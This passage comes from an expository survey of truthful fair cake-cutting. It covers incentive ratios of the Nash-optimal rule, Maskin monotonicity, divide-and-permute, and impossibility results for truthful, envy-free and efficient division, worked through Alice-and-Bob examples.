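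Bob gains because his share of the left part rises with his report. Bogomolnaia and Moulin call this property Responsive Shares and prove that the Nash-optimal rule has it. If someone raises only their bid for one good, their share of that good never falls. They regard the property as protection against dishonesty, because without it a person who came to like a good more might get less of it by saying so. It removes that reason to hide how much one likes a good, but it also makes it possible to gain by exaggerating.

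In the market description, Bob gets the extra land because misreporting leaves him more money to spend on the left part. He has one unit of play money, and nobody else wants the right part, so its price depends only on his own report. When he is honest, the right part costs him 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for the left part. When he reports 0.99, the right part costs 0.02, which leaves 0.98.

The lie would be riskier if Alice had some interest in the right part. Suppose she values the left part at 0.9 and the right at 0.1. Bob still gets 0.5 by being honest, and he can get almost 0.556 by reporting a value slightly below 0.9 for the left part. But if he reports more than 0.9, Alice appears to value the right part, relative to the left, more than he does. The rule then gives her all of the right part and Bob only 55.6% of the left, which is worth 0.444 to him. Bob can exaggerate safely only if he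 knows roughly what Alice wants.

The Nash-optimal rule does block one kind of lie. Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that it satisfies Independence of Lost Bids, which means that if someone changes their bid for a good they don't receive, and still doesn't receive it, the division stays the same. On the original two-part cake, Alice gains nothing by pretending to value the right part at 0.1 and the left at 0.9. Under relative leximin, the same lie raises her fraction of the left part from 55.6% to 58.8%, because it makes her share appear less valuable to her and the rule compensates.

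### How much a lie can gain

A rule's incentive ratio is the largest factor by which anyone can multiply the value of their share by lying. In the notation used earlier for strategy-proofness, it is the supremum of

$$\frac{V_i\big(M_i(v_i',v_{-i})\big)}{V_i\big(M_i(v_i,v_{-i})\big)}$$

over all groups, all true densities, all people $i$ and all false reports $v_i'$. A strategy-proof rule has a ratio of 1. Bob's lie shows that the Nash-optimal rule's ratio is at least 1.19.

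*The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* proves that it is exactly 2 when every density is flat on each of finitely many slices. Computer scientists already knew this bound for separate uniform goods. With a cake, people can also lie about where their tastes change, to make two different parts look like one. The bound still holds, even if the rule must give out the whole cake. The paper does not settle the bound for other densities, such as the curve that describes Bob's tastes on the river bank.

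The proof uses resource monotonicity. Suppose Alice lies and gets a share truly worth $L$ to her. We discard part of this share and keep a piece $S$ that is truly worth $L/2$ to her. If $S is chosen correctly, an honest Alice would get at least $L/2$ when the rule divides only the remaining cake. Restoring the discarded cake can't make her worse off, so she also gets at least $L/2$ when the rule divides the whole cake. Lying can therefore at most double her value.

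To find $S$, we compare each slice's true percentage of her share's value with the percentage implied by her false report. We discard every slice whose true percentage is less than half its reported one. The reported percentages add up to 100, so the discarded slices hold less than half of the share's true value. From the remaining slices, we keep just enough to be worth $L/2$.

The Nash-optimal rule lets Alice hold a slice if its value to her, divided by the value of her whole share, is at least as high as the same ratio for anyone else. Every slice in $S$ has a true ratio at least half as high as the reported one. Halving the value of her share doubles the true ratio, so her true valuation meets the condition for every slice where her false report did. Others may still hold slices that she should have under her true valuation, but correcting this can only help her. Bob got 0.596 by lying,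 so the argument guarantees him at least 0.298 if he is honest, and he actually gets 0.5.

A larger group can bring the gain close to the limit. The paper's example, with ten people, looks like this:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Each of the nine others | 0 | 1 | 9 |

If Alice reports honestly, she gets the first part, worth 10 to her, and the others share the rest equally. But nobody else wants the first part, so she can report that it is almost worthless to her and copy the others' values for the other two parts. Because her share then appears to be worth almost nothing, the rule also gives her nearly all of the second part. Her actual value for what she receives is almost 19. With $n$ people, this misreport multiplies her value by nearly $2-1/n$.

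### Monotone rules with no such limit

Resource monotonicity isn't enough for this bound, because the proof also relies on the Nash-optimal rule's test for who may hold a slice. The absolute utilitarian rule is both resource monotone and population monotone. On the two-part cake, it gives Alice the left part and Bob the right part, which is worth 0.2 to him out of a total of 1. If Bob claims the left part is worth 2 to him, he gets the entire cake and multiplies his value by five. If the right part were worth only 0.01 of his total, the same lie would multiply his value by 100.

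Monotonicity also does not rule out gains from misreporting in the related problem of budget division. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) study rules that divide a budget among projects based on which projects each voter reports liking. A voter's value is the share of the budget that goes to projects they like. Unlike a piece of cake, a project benefits everyone who likes it. Two of the rules satisfy a monotonicity condition weaker than strategyproofness, yet both have incentive ratios that grow in proportion to the number of voters.

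The maximum payment rule gives every voter control of an equal part of the budget. It finds the most popular project, assigns it the money of everyone who likes it, then repeats this with the remaining voters and projects. Suppose that, of 20 voters, eight like the library and the pool, three like the library and the park, seven like only the park, and two like only the pool. The library has 11 supporters and gets 55% of the budget. The park then gets 35% and the pool 10%.

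If one of the two pool supporters votes for the park instead, the park ties with the library. Suppose the rule breaks ties in favour of the park, which then gets 55%. All nine remaining voters like the pool, so it gets the other 45%. The dishonest voter's value rises from 10% to 45%. The proof by Aziz and colleagues uses elections of this form, in which the gain has no upper limit as the number of voters grows.

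The Nash-optimal rule has an incentive ratio of 2 in this problem too, and Aziz and colleagues prove that no rule satisfying one of its main fairness conditions can have a lower ratio. In almost all of their simulated elections, somebody could gain by misreporting under the Nash-optimal rule, but never by much.

Huang, Tao and colleagues argue in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) that a ratio of 2 keeps the temptation to lie within reasonable bounds. The worst case assumes that the liar knows everyone else's preferences and can work out the best false report, which takes effort. This argument is more convincing for a large group than for siblings dividing an inheritance, who may know each other's tastes well. On the two-part cake, Bob only has to know that Alice doesn't want the right part.

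People can gain more by lying together than by lying alone. For separate divisible goods, Huang and colleagues show that a group of liars cannot more than double the value of every member's share under the Nash-optimal rule. But in a group of $c$ people, one member can gain by a factor of up to $c+1$ without any of the others losing, so two people could almost triple the value of one person's share.

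### Buying honesty with cake

*The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare* also examines the Partial Allocation mechanism, which Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel proposed in 2013. It starts from the Nash-optimal division, but each person $i$ keeps only a fraction of their share:

$$y_i=\frac{\text{product of the others' values when } i \text{ takes part}}{\text{product of the others' values when } i \text{ is absent}}.$$

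The mechanism discards the rest of each person's share, and a person loses more the more their presence lowers the others' values. If person $i$ keeps the same fraction of everything in their share, what they keep is worth the product of everybody's values divided by a number that $i$ can't influence. An honest report maximizes this product, so lying can't help.

On the two-part cake, Alice would get a value of 1 without Bob and gets 0.625 with him. Bob therefore keeps 62.5% of a share worth 0.5, which leaves him with 0.3125. If he reports 0.99 for the left part, the value of his share rises to 0.596, but Alice's value falls to 0.505. He then keeps only 50.5% of his share and ends up with 0.301, so the lie no longer helps him. But when both are honest, Alice also ends up with 0.3125, so each gets much less than half of the cake's value. In general, everyone keeps at least $1/e$, or about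 37%, of their Nash-optimal value.

This makes the mechanism strategy-proof for separate uniform goods, but not for a cake if it always discards from the same side. Someone who wants only the right end of a stretch can claim to want all of it, so that the discarded portion comes from the end they don't want. The incentive ratio is then between about 1.44 and 2.72. If the mechanism instead chooses the discarded portion at random, nobody can raise their expected value by lying.

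Discarding less cake leaves people with more value but lets them gain more by lying. If each person keeps a fraction $y_i^{\,c}$ of their share, for some $c$ between 0 and 1, the incentive ratio is at most $2^{1-c}$ and everyone keeps at least $e^{-c}$ of their Nash-optimal value. With $c=1/2$, lying can raise someone's expected value by at most 41%, and everyone keeps at least 61% of their Nash-optimal value. The paper shows that even for separate goods, no deterministic rule with an incentive ratio of at most $\sqrt{2}$ can guarantee everyone more than 71%.

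For two people, another rule has a ratio of 4/3 and discards nothing. Each person marks the point that halves the cake's value for them. If Alice's mark is to the left of Bob's, she gets everything to the left of her mark, and he gets everything to the right of his. They then split the piece between the marks so that each gets at least half of its value by their own valuation. The rule is envy-free because each person already has half the cake's value, by their own valuation, before they split the middle.

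If the middle stretch is worth a fraction $m$ of the cake to Alice, she gets $1/2+m/2$ by being honest. She can't get more than $1/2+m$ by lying, because Bob always keeps everything beyond his own mark. Since $m$ is at most 1/2, lying can multiply her share by at most 4/3. The rule can be inefficient, though. On the six-slice cake that Bob values most in the middle, both marks are at the centre, so the rule gives the same wasteful division as cut-and-choose.

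If everyone must get a connected piece, the worst-case ratio of any envy-free rule grows in proportion to the number of people.

### What Maskin monotonicity does for incentives

Maskin monotonicity is useful when an organiser sets up a game whose outcome is a division of the cake, instead of asking people for their valuations. A Nash equilibrium of the game is a combination of moves from which nobody can gain by changing only their own move. (The Nash-optimal rule is a separate idea.) In *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, Maskin (1999) asks when a game can implement a rule, meaning that the game's equilibrium outcomes are exactly those the rule would choose, whatever people's preferences.

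Only a rule that satisfies Maskin monotonicity can pass this test. Suppose a division $X$ is an equilibrium outcome. Then neither Alice nor anyone else can get a better share by changing their own move. Now suppose preferences change, but no one comes to prefer a share that they previously ranked no higher than their share in $X$. Changing their move still can't get anyone a better share, so $X$ is still an equilibrium outcome and the rule must still choose it.

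With three or more people, Maskin monotonicity is also sufficient if the rule always chooses any outcome that everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks first. This condition, called no veto power, is automatically met when everyone always wants more of the goods, because two people can't both have everything.

The Nash-optimal rule fails Maskin monotonicity on the two-part cake. Suppose Bob's values for the left and right parts change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3. He already has the whole right part, so liking it more doesn't make any alternative better relative to what he has. Maskin monotonicity therefore requires the division to stay the same, which would give him 0.5625 by his new values. Instead, the rule raises Alice's fraction of the left part from 62.5% to 71.4% and leaves Bob with 0.5, so he would do better to report his old values.

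No game can implement an efficient, single-valued rule with equal treatment in Nash equilibrium on every cake made of uniform parts. Such a rule would have to be Maskin monotone, and Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that Maskin monotonicity implies Independence of Lost Bids. The Nash-optimal rule is the only rule of this kind that satisfies Independence of Lost Bids, and it isn't Maskin monotone.

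### Divide-and-permute

A rule that returns many divisions can avoid this problem. The rule that returns every envy-free division is Maskin monotone, and *Divide-and-Permute* (Thomson, 2004) gives a simple game that implements it. Two of the players each propose a division of the goods into labelled shares. Every player, including these two, names a way of rearranging the shares among the players. Everyone makes all their choices simultaneously.

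If the two proposed divisions differ, nobody gets anything. If they match, the organiser applies the rearrangements one after another, and each player receives the share that ends up in their place. Each player can get any share by choosing the right rearrangement, whatever the others have chosen.

This is why every equilibrium is envy-free. If Alice preferred Bob's share to her own, she could change her rearrangement and get it. The two proposals must also match, because otherwise either proposer could copy the other and get something instead of nothing. Conversely, any envy-free division is an equilibrium outcome. If both proposers name it and everyone leaves the shares where they are, nobody can get a share they like better by acting differently.

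The game works even for two people. With three or more, if the two proposals differ, the organiser can give the goods to the other players instead of throwing everything away. Thomson notes that the game also works for land and time. If people want single intervals of time and always prefer a longer interval to a shorter one inside it, the equilibria are efficient too.

In cut-and-choose, a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes gets the envy-free division that is best for her. Divide-and-permute doesn't favour any envy-free division over the others. On the half-chocolate, half-vanilla cake, if the players can propose only single cuts, every cut from 0.3125 to 0.5 is an equilibrium outcome, and Alice's value ranges from 0.6875 down to 0.5. The two proposers have to settle on the same cut on their own, and they need to know each other's tastes well enough to find an envy-free one. Players never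 report valuations, so the game doesn't make honest reporting safe.

### When the rule must give one answer

*Nash implementation and the bargaining problem* (Vartiainen, 2006) proves a similar impossibility for a simpler cake. Two people share a uniform cake of size 1, and each always wants more. They differ in how quickly their satisfaction rises with the amount, and so in their attitudes to risk. The outcome may be a lottery between several divisions. If the two people can't agree, both get nothing. A solution is symmetric if it gives both people the same satisfaction whenever their positions are interchangeable.

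Vartiainen shows that any efficient and symmetric solution that a game can implement must include the division with the largest product of satisfactions. He also shows that this division, taken alone as the solution, fails Maskin monotonicity. If satisfaction equals the amount for both people, each gets half of the cake. Suppose the second person becomes more cautious, and an amount $a$ now gives them satisfaction $\sqrt{a/2}$. Half of the cake still gives them 1/2, and because a cautious person likes lotteries less, any lottery they liked no better than half the cake is still no better. Maskin monotonicity therefore requires an equal split, but the largest product now gives the second person only a third of the cake. It follows that no efficient and symmetric solution that always selects a single pair of satisfaction levels can be implemented in Nash equilibrium.

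The smallest solution that can be implemented includes every efficient outcome that gives each person at least half the satisfaction they would get from the whole cake. In the example with the cautious person, that person's share could be anything from a quarter to a half. This result applies to games in which both people move at once. If they move in turn and each acts in their own interest at every stage, a sufficiently complex game can implement almost any bargaining solution, including the one that maximizes the product of their satisfactions.

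## When can a fair cake-cutting rule be truthful?

The Nash-optimal rule can at best limit how much a person gains by lying. A truthful rule prevents any such gain, but for most kinds of tastes it can't also guarantee everyone a proportional share.

### Protocols that ask questions

*A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting* studies deterministic protocols in the Robertson–Webb framework, where a referee asks people to cut the cake or to value a piece. Brânzei and Miltersen prove that when two people who value every part of the cake use a truthful protocol of this kind, the same person always gets the whole cake. With three or more such people, somebody always gets nothing.

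The larger group need not have a dictator. Brânzei (2015), in *Computational Fair Division*, gives an example in which Alice cuts the cake into two pieces she values equally, Bob takes the one he prefers, and Carl gets the other. Nobody can gain by lying, because Alice gets nothing regardless of how she cuts, Bob gets the piece he chooses, and Carl is never asked anything.

The proof starts from a truthful protocol in which everybody can end up with something, and turns it into one that uses only the values people report and ignores where the cuts fall. Suppose Alice makes the first cut, and honest answers would give her the stretch from 0.4 to 0.6. People with different tastes could report the same values but cut at 0.01 and 0.99, which would give Alice nearly the whole cake. So she gains a great deal if she makes her first cut where those tastes would put it and the others also answer as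 people with those tastes would. The others have no reason to do this, but truthfulness requires honesty to be best whatever they do, and in a protocol their answers can depend on hers.

The theorem also requires the participants to place all the cuts. If the referee may cut at a fixed point, a protocol can give Alice the left half and Bob the right half. That protocol is truthful, though either of them may get almost nothing they value.

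### Rules that use complete densities

When everyone submits a density at the same time, nobody can react to the others' reports. Huang and colleagues note that a truthful and fair rule is then easy to find for separate uniform goods, because the organiser can split each good equally. On a cake, however, people also report where one part ends and the next begins.

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2013), in *Truth, justice, and cake cutting*, show how a fair rule can reward misreporting. Suppose a rule marks every point where either person's reported value density changes, then gives Alice the left half of each stretch between marks and Bob the right half. Each person gets exactly half the cake's value, according to their own report. Now suppose Alice wants only the part from 0 to 0.5, and Bob reports that he values every part of the cake equally. If Alice reports honestly, the rule puts a mark at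 0.5 and she gets half of the part she wants. If she also claims to value every part equally, the whole cake is one stretch and she gets everything from 0 to 0.5.

Chen and colleagues asked whether any deterministic rule could be both truthful and fair for piecewise-constant densities, which are flat on each of finitely many slices. Bu, Song and Tao (2022), in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, proved that no truthful deterministic rule can be even proportional for these densities. This holds for two people who value every part of the cake, even if the rule may throw cake away.

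The proof assumes that a truthful and proportional rule exists and examines how it divides the cake for six pairs of reports. The table lists each person's density on the four quarters of the cake, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

| Case | Alice's report | Bob's report | What the rule must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Left half to Alice, right half to Bob |
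| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | The same |
| 3 | ½, ½, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | Quarters 1 and 3 to Alice, 2 and 4 to Bob |
| 4 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | ε, ε, 1, 1 | The same as in case 3 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1−ε, ε, 1, 1 | Left half to Alice, right half to Bob |
| 6 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | 1−ε, ε, 1, 1 | Impossible |

In case 1, each person needs half of the cake's length. The rule could choose any two halves, even ones made of scattered pieces, but we can relabel the parts so that Alice's half is on the left.

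In case 2, Bob no longer values the left half. Alice still needs half the length, so Bob can get at most half. He could get the right half by reporting uniform tastes, as in case 1, and no piece of that length is better for him, so a truthful rule must give it to him. Maskin monotonicity would require the same division, because Bob's share has not fallen relative to any alternative in his ranking.

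In case 3 Alice prefers the right half too. She can't get more than half the length, or she would have gained by making this report in case 2, where she cared only about length. Bob needs about half of the right side, since the left is almost worthless to him. The only division that satisfies these limits and gives Alice a proportional share splits each side equally. We can call her parts the first and third quarters.

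In case 4, Bob's report is the same as in case 2, so Alice still can't get more than half the length. By reporting as in case 3, she could get the first and third quarters, which are now the two she values most, so the rule must give her exactly those two quarters.

Case 5 is the same as case 2, except that Bob likes the first quarter almost as much as the right half. He can still get at most half the length, and he could get the right half by reporting as in case 2, so he gets the right half again.

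Case 6 combines Alice's report from case 4 with Bob's from case 5. Alice could claim uniform tastes and get the whole left half, as in case 5. The left half includes the first quarter, which is nearly all she cares about, so an honest report must also give her nearly all of that quarter. Bob can't get much more than half of the right side, or he would have gained by making this report in case 4. That half is worth about 1/4 to him, but he needs 3/8, which is half of the whole cake's value to him. The missing 1/8 has to come from about half of the first quarter, so Alice can't have nearly all of it.

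Case 6 is easy to divide fairly on its own, for instance by giving Alice the first quarter and Bob the rest. The contradiction comes from the other five cases. The truthfulness condition only links cases that differ in one person's report, so the proof must connect the first case to the last by changing one report at a time.

Bu and colleagues show that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee each of two people even 97.4031% of a proportional share, or about 48.7% of the cake's value. They leave open whether some lower guarantee is possible. In *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting*, Menon and Larson (2017) had already shown that a truthful rule can't be even approximately proportional if each person must get a connected piece.

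Requiring only that honesty be best when everybody else is honest doesn't help either. Bu and colleagues find that this is equivalent to requiring honesty to be best whatever the others report, because any densities they might falsely report could also be their true ones.

A random draw gets around the problem in a limited sense. Suppose the organiser finds $n$ shares that everybody values at exactly $1/n$ of the cake and hands them out at random. Whatever Alice reports, she is equally likely to get each share, so her expected value is $1/n$. Chen and colleagues show how to find the shares when densities consist of straight segments. For two people, they cut each segment into four equal lengths and put the outer two in one share and the inner two in the other. The two pairs are worth the same because the slope is constant. Brânzei gives a question-and-answer version in which everyone values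 every share at $1/n$ to within any chosen error.

This means nobody gains by lying on average, but it gives nobody a positive reason to be honest, and nobody gets more than $1/n$ even when tastes differ widely. Bu and colleagues add that people may differ in their attitudes to risk, and that a trustworthy source of randomness is hard to find.

### When people report only which parts they want

Chen and colleagues found a deterministic rule that is both fair and truthful for piecewise-uniform densities, meaning that each person wants certain parts of the cake, values every metre of them equally, and puts no value on the rest. Their example is a shared computer server, which a researcher can use at some times and not at others.

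With two people, the rule gives each person whatever only they want. It divides the part both want so that the two shares are as equal in total length as possible, and throws away what neither wants. Suppose Alice wants the stretch from 0 to 0.7 and Bob wants the stretch from 0.3 to 0.8. Together they want a length of 0.8, so each gets 0.4.

| Alice's report | Length each person gets | Length Alice gets that she really wants |
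|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.7 (the truth) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0 to 0.7, and 0.8 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If Alice hides some cake that only she wants, she loses all of it and gains at most half as much from the part they both want. If she claims extra cake, she gets cake she doesn't want and may lose some of the part they both want. Misreporting whether she wants the cake Bob wants never gets her more of it.

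For larger groups, the rule finds the set of people who together want the least cake per head, divides that cake equally among them, and repeats with the remaining people and cake. Suppose three people want the stretches from 0 to 0.1, 0 to 0.39 and 0 to 0.6. The first person gets 0.1, and the other two get 0.25 each. If the first person instead wants the stretch from 0 to 0.2, the first two people together want 0.195 per head, so they share 0.39 equally and the third gets the remaining 0.21.

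Chen and colleagues prove that the rule is truthful, envy-free, proportional and Pareto efficient. It makes the lengths people receive as equal as the reports allow, in a sense strong enough to maximise their product. It is therefore the Nash-optimal rule, with the unwanted cake thrown away, and is also resource monotone and population monotone. In the earlier example, Bob gained under the Nash-optimal rule by exaggerating how much more he liked one part than another. He cannot do that here because he can report only which parts he wants.

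The rule relies on throwing away unclaimed cake to be truthful. Suppose it had to split that cake equally instead, with Alice taking the left half. If Alice wants 0 to 0.6 and Bob wants 0 to 0.2, she gets 0.2 to 0.6 by reporting honestly, which is two-thirds of what she wants. If she claims to want only 0 to 0.2, she gets half of that stretch plus everything from 0.2 to 0.6, which is five-sixths of what she wants. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026) credits Bei and colleagues with a different rule for two people that is truthful and envy-free and gives out the whole cake.

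People may still want to hide their tastes from the others. For example, the reports of firms dividing advertising time could reveal when they plan to launch a product. In *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy*, Salman, Tassa and colleagues (2026) designed a version of Chen and colleagues' rule that splits each report among several servers. No minority of the servers can reconstruct a report, and each firm can learn its own share of the time without seeing anyone else's.

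### When every density rises along the cake

Bu and colleagues found another exception, for piecewise-constant densities that never fall from left to right. A mirror image of the rule works if no density ever rises. Their example is advertising slots on a web page, where everybody prefers the top but some care about it more than others. They call such densities "monotone", which here describes only the shape of a density, not how the rule responds to changes in the cake, the group or a valuation.

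For two people, Alice and Bob, the rule divides the cake into intervals on which Alice's reported value density is constant. It gives Alice the left half of each interval and Bob the right half, regardless of what Bob reports.

Suppose Alice's density is 0.5 on the left half of the cake and 1.5 on the right half, while Bob's is 1 throughout. Alice could make any of these reports:

| Alice's report | Her share | True value to her |
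|---|---|---|
| Her density rises at 0.5 (the truth) | 0 to 0.25, and 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Her density rises at 0.75 | 0 to 0.375, and 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Her density is the same throughout | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |

If Alice is honest, she gets exactly half the value of each stretch. If she lies about where her density rises, she still gets only left halves, and each is worth at most half the value of its stretch because her density rises. Bob's density rises too, so he values the right halves at least as much as the left ones and doesn't envy her. In Chen and colleagues' example, a similar rule failed because the part Alice wanted was on the left.

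With three people, the first gets the left third of each stretch where their density is constant. The second cuts what remains at each point where their density rises and gets the left half of each part. The third gets the rest. The rule is truthful and envy-free for any number of people, and it gives out the whole cake.

The value each person gets can depend on the order. If Bob goes first in the two-person example, he gets the left half of the cake, worth 0.5 to him, and Alice gets the right half, worth 0.75 to her. The first person always gets exactly a proportional share, while those who come later may get more. A rule is anonymous if the value people get doesn't depend on their place in the order. According to Bu and colleagues, Bei and colleagues proved that no truthful rule that gives out the whole cake can be anonymous, even if each person wants only a stretch that starts at the left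 end.

For two people, the rule is also resource monotone. If cake is added at either end and the densities still never fall from left to right, Alice gets half of a more valuable cake. Bob gets at least as much as before, because his parts can only grow longer or move to the right, where cake is worth at least as much to him.

The rule isn't Pareto efficient, however. When Alice goes first in the example, she and Bob each get a value of 0.5. Giving her the whole right half and him the whole left half would raise her value to 0.75 without lowering his.

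Bu and colleagues prove that no truthful and efficient rule can guarantee everyone a fixed fraction of a proportional share, however small the fraction. Suppose such a rule exists, and two people each value all parts of the cake equally. Call the one who gets the stretch at the right end Bob, and the other Alice. Now suppose Bob wants only that stretch. He must still get all of it, because otherwise he would gain by claiming to value all parts equally. Efficiency gives the rest to Alice. Finally, suppose Alice also wants mainly Bob's stretch and values the rest very slightly. Efficiency still gives her the rest, but it is now worth so little to her that the guarantee requires giving her some of Bob's stretch too. She could therefore have gained in the previous case by reporting these preferences.

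*Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations* (2013) concludes that dictatorships are the only rules that are both truthful and Pareto efficient for general piecewise-constant densities.

### When each person gets one interval

In *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents*, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026) identify exactly when fairness, efficiency and truthfulness are compatible if two people must each get a single interval. Like Thomson, they allow any continuous preferences under which an interval is better than any shorter one inside it.

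Each such preference has exactly one halving point, where the person is indifferent between the left and right pieces. As the cut moves right, the left piece keeps getting better and the right piece keeps getting worse, so they can be equally good only once.

The halving points determine which divisions are envy-free and efficient. If Alice's halving point is further left than Bob's, she must get the left piece, and the cut can be anywhere between the two points. If they have the same halving point, the cut must be at that point, and either person may get either piece. As before, every envy-free division of the whole cake into intervals is efficient among such divisions.

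Bhattacharya and Khare prove that a truthful, envy-free and efficient rule exists if and only if the preferences people may have include at most two different halving points in total. There may still be infinitely many preferences, since many can have the same halving point.

If there is only one possible halving point, the rule can always cut there and give the same person the left piece. If there are two, such as 0.4 and 0.6, it can let Alice's report decide the division:

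| Alice's halving point | Bob's halving point | Alice's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 0.6 |

Bhattacharya and Khare call this a divide-and-choose rule, although Bob never has to choose. If Alice's halving point is 0.4, his can't be further left, so he finds the right piece at least as good as the left. If hers is 0.6, he finds the left piece at least as good. His report doesn't affect the division, so he can't gain by lying. Alice can't gain by lying either. If her halving point is 0.4, she finds the piece from 0 to 0.4 as good as the piece from 0.4 to 1. Reporting 0.6 would get her only the piece from 0.6 to 1, which is worse. The same argument applies in reverse if her halving point is 0.6.

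The only other rule that works for two halving points swaps the roles of Alice and Bob. One person must therefore always be the divider, who never gets a piece they value more than the other piece.

### Why a third halving point breaks the rule

Suppose 0.5 is also possible, and that some rule still has all three properties. When both people report 0.5, it must cut there. Say Alice gets the left piece. (If Bob gets it, exchange their names.) The proof in Bhattacharya and Khare's appendix then works through four more pairs of reports:

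| Alice's halving point | Bob's halving point | Alice's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | The rest | At least 0 to 0.5 |

1. When Alice's halving point is 0.4 and Bob's is 0.5, the cut must be between those points, with Alice on the left. She could report 0.5 and get everything up to 0.5, so the cut must be at 0.5.
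2. When both points are 0.4, the cut must be there. If Bob got the right piece, he would have gained by reporting 0.4 in the previous step, where he received only the stretch from 0.5 to 1. Bob must therefore get the left piece and Alice the right.
3. When Alice's point is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, Bob must get the left piece. Alice could report 0.4 and get everything from 0.4 to 1, so the cut must be at 0.4.
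4. When Alice's point is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.5, Bob must get the left piece and the cut can't be further left than 0.5. But then Bob should have reported 0.5 in the previous step. He would have received at least the stretch from 0 to 0.5, instead of 0 to 0.4.

The argument works for any three different halving points. It also applies to additive values, since any point $c$ between 0 and 1 is the halving point of a density equal to $1/(2c)$ to the left of $c$ and $1/(2(1-c))$ to the right. The theorem still holds if we replace efficiency with the requirement that the rule give out the whole cake.

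A rule can satisfy any two of the three properties. Giving Alice the whole cake is truthful and efficient, and throwing it all away is truthful and envy-free. Cutting at Alice's halving point, then giving Bob the piece that contains his own halving point and Alice the other piece, is envy-free and efficient.

The rightmost-mark rule is also envy-free and efficient, and it is resource monotone, but it isn't truthful. If Alice's mark is at 0.4 and Bob's is at 0.6, Bob gets the piece from 0.6 to 1. If he instead reports 0.41, he gets the piece from 0.41 to 1.

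### Why separate pieces help

When a person's value density rises from left to right, the point that splits the cake into two halves of equal value to them can lie anywhere from the middle of the cake almost to its right end. Bhattacharya and Khare's theorem therefore rules out a truthful, envy-free rule that divides the whole cake into two intervals. The theorem doesn't rule out Bu and colleagues' rule, which gives people disconnected pieces.

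In the earlier example, Alice's halving point is at two-thirds. If the organiser had to make a single cut there, Bob would prefer the left piece if his density were flat and the right piece if it rose steeply. The organiser would have to ask him which he preferred, and Alice's share would then depend on his answer. If a share can consist of separate pieces, the organiser can give Alice the left half of each flat stretch and Bob the right half, because Bob will find the right halves at least as good however his density rises. As with two halving points, the organiser knows in advance which share Bob will accept.

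Allowing separate pieces also makes more divisions possible, so it is harder for a rule to be efficient. Trading some of the separate pieces can improve Bu and colleagues' division, as when Alice's value rose from 0.5 to 0.75.

### When people have an ideal quantity at each end

Bhattacharya and Khare also consider people who can have too much cake. Each person has two ideal pieces, one starting at the left end of the cake and one finishing at the right end. These pieces may differ in length, but the person likes them equally and likes no other interval more. A piece at either end gets worse as its length moves further above or below the ideal for that end.

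No value density, even one that is negative in places, can produce such preferences if the ideal piece is smaller than the whole cake. Suppose the ideal pieces are $[0,a]$ and $[b,1]$, each worth $M>0$. If they overlap or touch, the whole cake consists of $[0,b]$, which has nonnegative value, and $[b,1]$, which is worth $M$. The whole cake is then worth at least as much as an ideal piece, a contradiction. If there is a gap between them, extending $[0,b]$ to the whole cake adds $M$ to its value. But $[0,b]$ is already longer than the ideal, so extending it should lower its value.

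The impossibility remains if the permitted preferences include three that always favor more cake and have different halving points. But a simple rule works if there is a point $c$ such that every ideal piece on the left ends at or before $c$ and every ideal piece on the right starts at or after $c$. The rule gives Alice her ideal piece on the left and Bob his on the right. Neither can gain by lying, because honesty already gives each of them the best possible share. The rule may leave some cake in the middle, but it is still efficient because neither person wants more.

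Bhattacharya and Khare give an example in which a person's satisfaction with an interval of length $q$ is $q\,e^{-q/p}$, so the ideal length is $p$ wherever the interval is. If nobody's $p$ is more than 1/2, then $c=1/2$ works. In another example, the ideal length depends on location. With $p=0.25$, it is a quarter of the cake at the left end and two-fifths at the right end, and any $c$ from 0.25 to 0.6 separates those two pieces.

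If no such point exists, two people's ideal pieces may overlap, and at least one person may not get theirs. Bhattacharya and Khare leave open which other sets of these preferences allow a truthful, envy-free and efficient rule. If the good is uniform and people care only about the amount they get, the uniform rule has all three properties.

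## When people report an ideal amount, which rules make honesty safe?

If the good is uniform, each person can report a single number, and a rule can be truthful, efficient and fair at once. As in the working-hours example, preferences are single-peaked, and the rule must hand out the whole good even if people want less in total. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2023), in *All sequential allotment rules are obviously strategy-proof*, give the example of hobby gardeners who must divide a whole plot of land, although each may want to cultivate only part of it.

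Suppose the plot is 1 hectare. Alice's ideal is 0.2 hectares, Bob's is 0.5 and Carl's is 0.7. The ideals add up to 1.4, so there is a shortage, and an efficient rule gives nobody more than their ideal. Writing $p_i$ for person $i$'s ideal amount, the uniform rule gives them

$$x_i=\min\{p_i,\lambda\}\ \text{ in a shortage},\qquad x_i=\max\{p_i,\lambda\}\ \text{ in a surplus},$$

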